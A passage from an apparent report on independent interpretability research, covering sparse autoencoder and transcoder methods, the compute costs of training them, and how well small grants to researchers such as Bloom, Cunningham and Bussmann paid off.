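The group then showed absorption in a real but small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Anyone reading the larger dictionary would miss that the model treats Lily as a female name.

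On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the nested autoencoders had much less absorption than standard designs. They were also better at classifying text with a few features and at erasing a chosen concept from the model. They rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues found that the nested autoencoders often kept or improved their performance on such practical tasks as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. This is the most valuable result, because researchers would not have to train a range of sizes and choose among them.

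Later tests are less favorable to Bussmann's methods. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes nested autoencoders as tending to be at or near the top in such tasks, but adds that nothing ensures that they find the same useful features in each training run. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses both of Bussmann's methods as baselines. With a single feature, BatchTopK classified text correctly 77.0 per cent of the time and the nested version 77.4 per cent, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. With five features, the two were nearly equal.

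Those comparisons used an L0 of 200 to 400, however, while Bussmann and colleagues give their main figures for an L0 of 40. They report less absorption across a wide range of sparsity levels, but training favors absorption because it leaves one fewer feature active, and that matters less when an autoencoder can use hundreds. The nested design probably helps most where researchers want very sparse descriptions.

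### Imitating a layer

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations at one point, but they reveal little about how the model computes the activations at the next. MLP layers are the main obstacle. An interpretable feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so one feature's effect on another through an MLP depends on the input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with something easier to follow. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the layer's output from the layer's input:

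L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, x̂ is the transcoder's output and z holds the strengths of its features. An autoencoder would compare x̂ with x. The transcoder imitates the layer using more units, only a few of which are active at a time.

This allows a simple calculation of how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. Each transcoder feature has a direction that it writes to the residual stream and a direction that it reads from it. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

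(strength of i on this input) × (direction i writes · direction j reads)

If the dot product is 0.5 and feature i has strength 4, it adds 2 to feature j before j's threshold applies. On another input, where i has strength 1, it adds 0.5. The dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can list a feature's possible causes without running any text. Cunningham and colleagues had tried to link features from the weights alone in 2023 and got nothing meaningful. (The calculation covers only the direct path and treats the scaling between layers as fixed.)

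Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness to the original model and readability of features. The team then used transcoders to re-examine a known circuit in GPT-2 small that handles "greater than", for example when the model completes a span of years with a later year.

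The connection with small grants is weakest here. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, and Nanda was again the mentor. The method has spread to biology, though. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoders to AI models of individual cells, on the grounds that they capture how a model behaves in general, while an autoencoder's features depend on the input.

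### Simple probes and the 2025 reassessment

Robert Huben raised a more basic objection than absorption in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, where he asks whether a dictionary can deliver "called-shot" features, meaning features that a researcher names in advance. Anthropic's team had measured how often the text was relevant to a feature's concept when the feature was active. Huben wanted to know how likely a dictionary was to contain a feature for a concept that mattered. He found no counterpart in Anthropic's larger dictionary for 15 safety-related features, including one for the steps in making a nuclear weapon, such as enrichment. He argued that if a single feature could settle whether a model was safe, finding it might depend on the training run's random initialization.

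He also doubted that features could serve as alarms. Suppose an operator shuts an AI system down whenever its "code error" feature is active. That feature, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, also responds weakly to unrelated text, so a low threshold would cause constant false alarms and a high one would miss real errors.

In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested the method on a practical task of this kind, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with simple probes. A probe is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, here harmful and harmless requests, so that its dot product with the activations separates the two groups. The probes did better, and the team moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

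With the probe, a researcher can name a concept, collect examples and get a direction for it, which Huben said was not possible with a dictionary. This takes far less compute than training a dictionary, so the result leaves researchers little reason to use a sparse autoencoder for known concepts.

It is weaker evidence about unknown concepts. Nobody can label examples of a concept they have not thought of, so they cannot train a probe to find it. Because a dictionary is trained without labels, it can find concepts for which a researcher would never have built a probe. This is the best remaining argument for the method, but it is difficult to test because there is no list of unexpected concepts to score a dictionary against.

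In the same year, Bussmann and colleagues reported that a simple change in training had overcome failures that looked like fundamental barriers, and suggested that other problems might be easier than people thought. Nanda was also an author of that paper, so the optimistic and the sceptical evidence came partly from the same person. By then he was advising MATS applicants to try simpler methods first.

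Better measurement is probably the more lasting outcome. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues complain that most earlier work had judged autoencoders by stand-in measures "with unclear practical relevance". That fairly describes the reconstruction figures in the BatchTopK paper. Their benchmark instead scores dictionaries on a range of tests. The 15 authors, who include Lin, Tigges, Bloom and Chanin, four of the people behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

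In 2026 the grantees' methods are in standard use, though the field expects less of them than it did. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK in every autoencoder and tries to correct one of the method's assumptions. BatchTopK treats each token's features as independent of its neighbours', as *Priors in Time* (2025) points out, although a text about the law in one sentence is usually about the law in the next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets features last for different lengths of time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a rival way to recover nested concepts, and its experiments on artificial data use code published by Bussmann's group.

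Neuronpedia also now covers a wider range of methods. Its 2026 menu still has sparse autoencoder evaluations and a circuit-tracing tool, but the entries marked as new are for other techniques, including a "Jacobian Lens" and "Natural Language Autoencoders".

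## How far does the compute in a small grant go?

A grantee can train a sparse autoencoder on a small language model for a few dollars. The cost rises steeply when the research needs hundreds of autoencoders or a model with billions of parameters. Some models are unavailable at any price because their developers do not release the weights.

### What one dictionary costs

Cunningham and colleagues trained each dictionary for the 2023 paper in less than an hour on a single A40, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. CoreWeave donated the computing, so they paid nothing. A few months later, Bloom quoted GPU prices of about 50 cents to $3 an hour, at which a run would have cost at most $3.

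In a progress report to his donors on Manifund, Bloom estimated that one dictionary for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers would cost $432, assuming 12 hours per dictionary at $3 an hour. He called this a lower bound, because he would also have to try different settings, study larger models and analyse the features afterwards. His computing budget was $10,000 a year, and he thought he might need two to five times as much. The top of that range, $50,000, is close to the $51,400 that donors gave to his whole project, according to Manifund's list of transactions.

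When he released the dictionaries in February 2024, he gave much lower figures. Until the week before, a run had taken him about 20 hours, which he thought might cost $10 on an A6000, a workstation GPU. After some changes, a run took 3 hours.

| Bloom's estimate | Price per hour | Hours | One dictionary | Twelve dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | $3 | 12 | $36 | $432 |
| February, old settings | $0.50 | 20 | $10 | $120 |
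| February, new settings (same GPU assumed) | $0.50 | 3 | $1.50 | $18 |

The hourly price explains a factor of six. Bloom did not say what he expected to rent for $3, but it was probably a faster GPU or a more expensive provider. The hours fell because he made the job smaller. The 20-hour run trained about 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens, and the 3-hour run trained about 25,000 on 300 million. Half the features on 30 per cent of the tokens is 15 per cent of the work, and 15 per cent of 20 hours is 3 hours, so ghost gradients aren't needed to explain the shorter run.

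The $18 also leaves out the dictionaries that he trained and threw away while he was learning the method.

### How the cost grows

For each token, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with every feature direction. If the vector has d numbers and the dictionary has F features, that takes d × F multiplications and about as many additions. The decoder needs the same again, which makes 4dF operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many as computing the output, so the total for N tokens is about

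operations ≈ 12 × d × F × N

Templeton and colleagues give the same relationship for their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the compute needed for a fixed d grows with the number of features times the number of training steps.

The formula is unreliable for very small runs. Scaled from Bloom's 3-hour run, it gives a training time of two and a half minutes for a dictionary of 1,024 features on Pythia-70M, even with three passes through 50 million vectors. Running the language model and moving data probably took up much of the time Cunningham and colleagues reported.

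Suppose a grantee wanted to match one of the dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 2B. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of dictionaries with 65,536 features each, trained on 8 billion tokens.

| | Bloom, GPT-2 small | Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation vector (d) | 768 | 2,304 | 3 |
| Features (F) | 24,576 | 65,536 | 2.67 |
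| Tokens (N) | 300 million | 8 billion | 26.7 |
| Hours on Bloom's GPU | 3 | 640 | 213 |

Training one dictionary would take the GPU nearly four weeks and cost $320 at 50 cents an hour, or $1,920 at $3. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this size at three points in each of the model's 26 layers, or 78 in all. Repeating all 78 with a single setting of the sparsity penalty would cost between about $25,000 and $150,000. The LTFF's median interpretability stipend was $40,000, which had to cover the recipient's living expenses.

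This calculation assumes that every operation takes as long as it did on Bloom's GPU, that the vectors are equally long at all three points, and that running Gemma adds no more time than running GPT-2 did. The assumption about speed is probably too pessimistic. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 vectors with a dictionary of 131,072 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. The formula gives at least 1,280 hours for the same job on Bloom's GPU. Better hardware explains some of the gap, and careful engineering that one person would struggle to copy probably explains much of the rest.

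The assumption about Gemma is too optimistic. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. To get activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a researcher has to run about half of its 2.6 billion parameters, which takes about 2.6 billion operations per token, compared with only 1.8 billion to train the autoencoder. Google's team saved the activations to disk and reused them for many dictionaries. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them again.

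An individual can't easily do the same, because 8 billion vectors from one point in Gemma 2 2B take up about 74 terabytes. Bloom instead kept a buffer of about 500,000 vectors, or 1.5 gigabytes, and refilled it as he trained.

Memory can stop a project that the grantee could otherwise afford. A dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the language model. The usual training method keeps four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its latest gradient and two running averages. At 32 bits each, these take 77 gigabytes, and an A40 GPU has 48 gigabytes of memory.

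### Sweeps and scoring

A researcher rarely knows the right settings in advance. Trying five sparsity penalties and three learning rates on each of GPT-2's 12 layers would take 180 runs. At Bloom's higher estimate of $36 a run, that comes to $6,480, about two thirds of his yearly budget, for one set of dictionaries on one small model. At $1.50 a run, it comes to $270. Cheaper training therefore helps a grantee more by allowing a much wider search for settings than by lowering the cost of the final dictionaries.

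Better methods can also replace some of the search for good settings. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations to have the same average squared length at every point in the model, and the same settings then transferred more reliably between layers. Bloom had avoided a sweep by using one penalty for all 12 layers, but he did not rescale the activations this way.

Finding out what the features mean can cost far more than training them. Cunningham and Smith expected to pay 20 cents a query in 2023. At that price, one query for each of the 294,912 features in Bloom's 12 dictionaries would have cost about $59,000. Prices must have fallen a long way since, because Neuronpedia's 50 million explanations would have cost $10 million at that rate.

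### The largest efforts

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They first trained a wide range of autoencoders to learn how best to divide a fixed compute budget between features and training steps. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Even with this preparation, about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, so outsiders cannot work out what the project cost.

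Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope used over 20 per cent as much computing as it took to train GPT-3. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. A model with 4 layers has 10 pairs of reading and writing layers, and one with 26 has 351, so the number of operations in the simple method grows with roughly the square of the depth. They found a way to make it grow roughly in proportion to the depth, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

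Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the release, gives the totals for storage and parameters.

| | Language model | Features per dictionary | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 1 million to 34 million | Model size withheld |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of activations |
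| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 1 trillion parameters trained, about 110 petabytes stored |

No small grant could pay for any of these. More money would not have helped with Claude, because training a dictionary requires the model's activations and Anthropic does not release the weights. Outsiders could study only the features that Anthropic chose to publish, as Huben did in his review. OpenAI's 2026 fellows face a similar limit because they get only API access.

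### What has eased the limit

Grantees could study open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the start. Published dictionaries have since removed much of the cost of training their own. A grantee can download a Gemma Scope dictionary instead of spending hundreds or thousands of dollars to train a similar one, and can browse its features on Neuronpedia. According to Google DeepMind, researchers have used the first Gemma Scope release to study hallucination, identify secrets a model has learned and train safer models.

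The downloads also let researchers make comparisons with little compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* used SAELens to train its BatchTopK and nested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on just under 50 million tokens, then compared them with Gemma Scope's. By the same scaling, the smallest of the paper's dictionaries, with 16,384 features, would take about an hour to train on Bloom's GPU. Google had used 4 billion tokens for that size, 80 times as many.

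Researchers who use a published dictionary are limited by its makers' choices, though. The first Gemma Scope covered mostly base models, which have no training as chat assistants. It included chat dictionaries for only three layers of one model, so a researcher studying how chat models refuse requests had little to work with. The second release has a chat version of every dictionary. There may not be a third, because the team reports in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

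Shared access helps with models too large to run on a rented GPU. Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a software library and a service that provide it. A researcher uses the library, NNsight, to write an experiment in ordinary PyTorch code, such as recording or changing the activations at one layer. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to the service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs it on a copy of the model that many users share. This suits experiments that need a few thousand activations better than training a large dictionary, which needs billions.

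Some funders now pay for computing separately. In 2024 Nanda gave four MATS scholars $16,047, about $4,000 each, to scale up a new method before an ICLR deadline, according to Manifund. A Manifund progress report that appears to come from the same group is about gradient routing, a way of training a network so that chosen computations end up in chosen parts of it. The group calls the money "critical" for one set of results in its paper, and also used it to test the method on larger language models. Two members were later writing a research agenda and advising other projects without pay, and said they would welcome funding for their time.

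Bloom preferred access to a cluster, or credit that he could spend only on computing, because he did not want the stress of being handed a large sum for it. Others had to cover both computing and salary with one small grant. In *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, Thaman, who had been paying for the research himself, asked for $15,000, mainly to rent A100 GPUs, with the rest as a modest salary. Marcus Abramovitch, who had also backed Bloom, gave $8,500 and said it covered the computing and a very low minimum salary. He thought that if the project succeeded, it would yield perhaps ten times as much interpretability per dollar as most proposals he saw, but he worried about the track record of people working without a mentor.

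The largest offer came on 24 August, when Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. That is more than the LTFF's median stipend, but the credits can't cover living costs. Interpretability is not one of the company's three listed areas of interest. However, the company does ask what mechanisms cause a model to change broadly after narrow fine-tuning, and it welcomes other ideas, so an interpretability researcher could make a case. The credits would probably be most useful for producing altered models to study.

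AI coding agents save labour, the other large cost of a solo project, but they don't reduce the GPU bill. For example, Larson's tool for TransformerLens has Claude draft adapters for new models. It is unclear what such agents cost independent researchers. Manifund's ledger lists Nanda's 2026 interpretability regrants only by title and sum, without showing whether any of the money paid for coding agents.

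### Which questions suited small models

Some of the best-known work by independent researchers needed little compute. Replicating Conjecture's experiment took artificial data and a tiny autoencoder. Rumbelow and Watkins found the first glitch tokens by looking at the embeddings of models that anyone could download. A steering vector needs only a pair of prompts, and a probe needs a set of labelled examples, so a grantee can try either on a large model if someone else hosts it. Lieberum and colleagues contrast both techniques with sparse autoencoders, which they call "highly expensive and difficult to train".

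Work on training methods also suited small budgets, because a researcher can compare many designs on a small model and leave large-scale training to someone else. Bussmann and colleagues demonstrated their nested autoencoders on a model trained on children's stories and on Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind then used the technique throughout Gemma Scope 2, and credits it with finding more useful concepts and fixing some flaws in the first release. The two projects were already connected, since Nanda was an author of both papers.

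Small models could not show whether dictionaries would work at all on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues write that this had been a major concern after Anthropic's one-layer study, and only a company with such a model could settle the question. A small model also can't show much about behaviour that it lacks. Google DeepMind considers its tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters essential for studying behaviours that emerge only at scale, and it built the chat versions to study questions such as how jailbreaks work and whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal state. Tracing a computation through a whole model is even harder for an individual because it requires a dictionary at every layer.

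Results from a small model also may not carry over to a slightly larger one. A grantee who could afford to test BatchTopK only on GPT-2 small would have reported that it clearly beat JumpReLU, but that advantage did not fully hold up on Gemma 2 2B.

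## What became of the researchers, and was the money well spent?

The LTFF gave Hoagy Cunningham a stipend in October 2023. By the following year he was working at Anthropic and had co-written its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues believed Anthropic had hired more than one of the fund's sparse autoencoder grantees but did not name them, so Cunningham remains the clearest case.

The fund's 26 interpretability grants from this period went to 20 named people and a few who asked for anonymity. Seven of the 20 have a clear public result.

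| Grantee | Interpretability stipends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | 2023 sparse autoencoder paper; joined Anthropic |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | Same paper |
| Aidan Ewart | $7,929 | Same paper; moved on to research on misuse |
| Bilal Chughtai | $90,544 (two grants) | Second author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* |
| Sviatoslav Chalnev | $75,000 (two grants) | Paper on steering with sparse autoencoders, as a MATS fellow |
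| Jay Bailey | $50,000 | Forum post with Bloom on the gridworld model |
| Bryce Meyer | $50,000 | TransformerLens, until Meyer stepped back |

These seven received about $349,000, a third of the money. Five have a paper, one maintained software that hundreds of projects use, and one published on a forum. One of the seven joined an AI company, but it is unclear how many of the others are still independent, have started a doctorate or have left the field. The remaining 13 may have done as well or better, and may be missing from the table only because nobody has followed up on them. Nobody seems to have published a list of where they went.

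The table also makes the grants look more productive than they were. The 2023 preprint came out a month before the stipends listed beside Cunningham, Smith and Ewart. Chughtai's stipends were for two projects other than the listed paper, which is a survey with 29 authors.

Some of the researchers with the best-documented careers are not in the table. ML Anthology lists eight publications by Joseph Bloom from 2024 to 2026. Five appeared at main conferences or in a journal, and three at workshops, including an early version of the absorption paper. Lucius Bushnaq, whom the LTFF paid to work on modularity, is another author of the *Open Problems* survey. David Udell, who co-wrote the steering paper as an independent researcher, stayed independent for at least another year because the fund gave him $80,000 in December 2023 for twelve months of alignment research and computing.

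The grant to Bart Bussmann may be the best bargain on the list. The LTFF paid him $9,057 to spend two months testing whether he was suited to alignment research and writing up the experience. He later invented the nested autoencoders that Google DeepMind used in Gemma Scope 2. MATS and others paid for much of his work in between, so the grant deserves credit for starting his career at most.

Bloom and Johnny Lin, who founded Decode Research, are the clearest examples of people who began on small grants and became founders. Marius Hobbhahn took a similar route, though it is unclear whether a grant paid for any of his independent work. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he had a doctorate in machine learning, did independent alignment research, published interpretability posts on LessWrong, and now runs Apollo Research.

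Failures are much harder to find than successes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they describe in detail are probably unrepresentative of the average one. In an earlier outside evaluation, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) assessed each grantee but kept the individual verdicts private because people might find them unfair or stressful. That decision was humane, but it means donors can read about successful grantees such as Cunningham and not about any who spent six months and produced nothing.

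### What MATS reports about its alumni

Figures for larger groups exist only for MATS, which compiles them itself and uses them to recruit. In a 2026 call for applicants, MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. MATS does not give the share doing independent research.

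In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that 49 per cent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4 per cent were working on making AI more capable. The first two figures add up to 78 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that MATS advertises now. If MATS still counts the same way, the 80 per cent includes people living on grants, and perhaps some who are between jobs.

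MATS followed up about five months after its 2024 extension, the phase in which many people first worked without close supervision. It found that 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some safety work. Three quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code, and about 43 per cent of the whole group had work accepted at a conference. That is a good rate for people so early in their careers, though they had already passed two rounds of selection.

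MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It cautions that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and suggests reading the results as an upper bound. Parts of the analysis are hard to believe even as an upper bound. MATS reports that between half and all of each cohort are at a frontier AI company, but also that most respondents are at AI safety organisations. In its commentary, it ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above skills as the main benefits, but "increased research/technical skill" comes first in its table, with 32 mentions.

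In the cohorts from summer 2023 to spring 2024, 18 of 20 respondents reported receiving funding after MATS, compared with 16 of 63 in the four groups from 2025. The true fall is probably smaller, because recent alumni have had less time to apply and MATS counted a missing answer as a no. But the fall is consistent with MATS's move to paying for its own extension.

### Cheap by any comparison

The strongest argument for the grants is their low cost. The $1.06 million that the LTFF spent on interpretability stipends would pay for about 13 years of research at Smith's rate of $80,000 a year, but less than three at the $400,000 or more that the fund's managers thought some grantees could earn at an AI company. A grantee therefore has to be only about a fifth as productive as a company researcher for the same money to produce as much research.

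That overstates the advantage somewhat, because a salaried researcher also gets computing, colleagues and a manager. MATS is a closer comparison. In summer 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, or $2,250 a week before housing, meals and staff. Smith's stipend was about $1,540 a week with nothing added. The solo grant is about a third cheaper, but much of the difference is GPU time that an interpretability researcher would need to find elsewhere.

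Either sum is tiny compared with the rest of the field's funding. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in total in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and a year of LTFF interpretability stipends is about 0.25 per cent of that. At this scale, the money lost on a wasted stipend matters less than the grantmaker's and grantee's time, because a talented person's year on the wrong problem is a bigger loss to the field than the $80,000.

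The second argument is that grants let people work on ideas no employer has asked for. Several on the fund's list would have been hard to pursue at a company in 2023. Danielle Ensign got $60,000 to look for circuits in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Thomas Kwa proposed to prove how accurate a one-layer model is, and to find features with a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that breaks data into parts that are added together, never subtracted. Joseph Kwon planned to study where existing methods of probing a model's internals fail. Such variety is worth paying for when nobody knows which approach will work. But many of the other grants extended a mentor's project or followed the year's most popular method, which weakens the argument.

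The third argument is recruitment, which appeals to funders because the employer then pays the researcher. If a $35,923 stipend helps someone become an Anthropic researcher, the donor gets years of interpretability research for the price of a few months. Some donors would not count this as a success, since they think the AI companies are the source of the danger. The companies might also have hired the same people anyway.

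### Who applies, and who has already said no

Adverse selection is the worry that people who apply for a particular kind of funding are disproportionately those whom other funders have turned down. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) lists anonymised applications that the LTFF rejected, many of which other funders later paid for. Linch is Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the payout report. Some applicants had received a research grant before and produced nothing, without explanation. Others had produced results too mediocre to justify more money, which was perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list. One applicant had presented a standard line of work as new.

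Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. This matters more as the number of funders grows. Austin Chen of Manifund wrote in a comment that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on about 2 of its 20 or so grants.

Chen doubted that the problem deserved much effort. He thought that grants to improve the long-term future were more like early investments in startups, where one enormous success pays for 99 failures. He gave two invented examples to show when this comparison holds. In the first, out of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all of them yields 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, so funding everything yields −1,000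 and careful screening becomes essential.

Even the first example supports some screening. A screen that removes the four harmful projects yields 1,000 if it keeps the good one, and it is better than funding everything unless it rejects the good project more than 40 per cent of the time. Screening also matters more when money is short. Ten grants picked at random from the 100 are worth 60 on average, compared with about 104 if the four harmful projects are removed first.

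How far this applies to interpretability depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Jeff Kaufman objected to Chen that an investor can lose only the investment, while a charitable grant can make things worse, for instance by paying for clumsy outreach. A failed interpretability stipend mostly just wastes the money. The main exception is research that speeds up AI development, which the managers worried the steering work might do. For most of these grants, though, Chen's first example seems the better model, and the fund's habit of backing one manager's enthusiasm makes sense.

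Linch, an LTFF manager, also admits to once being too cautious. Linch had a few concerns about an applicant, began to investigate, and found that another funder had already paid the applicant without doing the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to be justified. Excessive caution does the most harm to people like first-time applicants with no institution behind them.

### Short contracts and other people's agendas

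A six-month grant leaves little time to recover from setbacks. Some of the repeat applicants whom the LTFF rejected for mediocre results may just have had a bad six months. The fund did make longer grants, including $71,695 to Nicky Pochinkov for a year of research on whether language models divide into separable parts, and $200,000 to John Wentworth for a year on how systems form natural abstractions. The argument for short grants is that they are easy to stop. They also let people such as Bloom string several together and change direction between them, though this meant always having another application to write.

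Duplication is easier to defend. Cunningham and colleagues' work overlapped with Anthropic's, which gave the field a second check on the method at very little cost. The complaint is stronger for later grants, made when companies were training dictionaries on a scale no grantee could match.

The influence of mentors is a more serious problem for anyone who values independence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-authored five of Bloom's eight listed publications and mentored or funded many of the other people named so far. A newcomer who wants a paper, a reference and a grant has good reasons to work on what Nanda finds interesting.

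The grantees' publications do more than promote their mentors' methods, though. Bussmann, Bloom, Sharkey and Nanda co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a 2025 conference paper whose title is a blunt criticism of the method that had made several of them known. Mentors seem to have narrowed the questions grantees studied more than the conclusions they reached.

### Jobs instead of grants

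The most common objection is that hiring people into organisations does more good than paying them to work alone. Even an LTFF manager thought this was true for many applicants. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, considers independent research a worse option for many of the proficient researchers and engineers whom MATS turns away. He describes the alternative to a programme like MATS as junior researchers getting a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails.

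The reply is that there are not enough jobs. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations, even those with money, lacked senior people to supervise new staff. They therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision, and relied more on references from trusted colleagues than on interviews, credentials or publications. Kidd had said earlier that organisations struggle to grow even when they have extra cash. A donor who refuses a stipend can't assume that an employer will hire the applicant instead.

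In those interviews, some employers complained that a three-month fellowship is too short to distinguish people who can really work alone from those who do well under close supervision. A year on a personal grant is a fairly good test of this. But working alone, besides being lonely, usually leaves a researcher without what employers most want, a reference from a respected researcher who has watched them work.

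Most technical organisations currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. But a majority of the interviewees expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine work. MATS Research suggests that training such people may already be worth more than training people to work on existing projects. This seems to favour personal grants, which give people practice in choosing a problem. It may equally count against giving them to beginners, who will find it hard to choose well and can no longer make up for it by writing code, since an agent would write it faster.

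These impressions come from 23 conversations, and MATS has an interest in concluding that employers rely on fellowships. One reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 forecast had held up and was told that MATS had not formally checked, but that the broad types of researcher it had described still seemed right.

### What would have happened without the grants

Anthropic would very probably have published its paper on the best-known result without the grants, so the stipends there added a second version of the evidence, some public code and a few trained people. The case for the grants is stronger for tools such as Neuronpedia and SAELens, because no company seemed to be building free ones for anyone to use.

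It is much less clear what the researchers would have done without the grants. Cunningham might have joined Anthropic straight from MATS. Bussmann might have applied to MATS without the two months of paid exploration. Someone with less savings or a family to support might not have done so, and a public list of grants does not show who was in that position.

Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes how the funder surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and 2023 about what had shaped their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants. The respondents were working on catastrophic risks or likely to start, so the surveys are a good source on what helped those who stayed but a poor one on success rates. A grant programme that helped ten people out of ten could produce the same answers as one that helped ten out of a hundred.

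The LTFF's managers told donors in 2023 that they were working on retrospective evaluations, with outside groups where possible, but gave no publication date. The evaluations would cover study stipends in particular. The managers' own light checks suggested that these stipends often helped people move into useful work quickly.

The fund's records would allow a better test than any survey. The fund raised its bar in November 2022, so an applicant who scored 2.3 just before then got a stipend and one who scored 2.3 just after did not. Since the applicants did nothing to cause this difference, comparing where the two groups are now would be close to an experiment. Some of the rejected applicants will have found other money, the managers' scoring may have drifted, and only a handful of people in either group would be interpretability researchers, but the comparison would still be far better evidence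 than a list of successes.

### What funders have advised since

The largest funder has moved from waiting for applications towards seeking out candidates. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that the organization expects to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donor alone, and that it closed an open call for proposals to free its staff for strategy and headhunting. Coefficient Giving says it would rather do both but doesn't have enough people. Headhunting works best for candidates the staff or their contacts have heard of. Bloom would have been hard to find that way, because few people had noticed his gridworld posts.

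The regrantors on Manifund still act faster and on less evidence, but many of their largest recent grants have gone to organisations, including $100,000 to keep Apart Research running and $100,000 in bridge funding for Lyptus Research. EA Funds promises that the LTFF's successor will make early, fast grants and tolerate failure, much as Chen wanted funders to do. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon.
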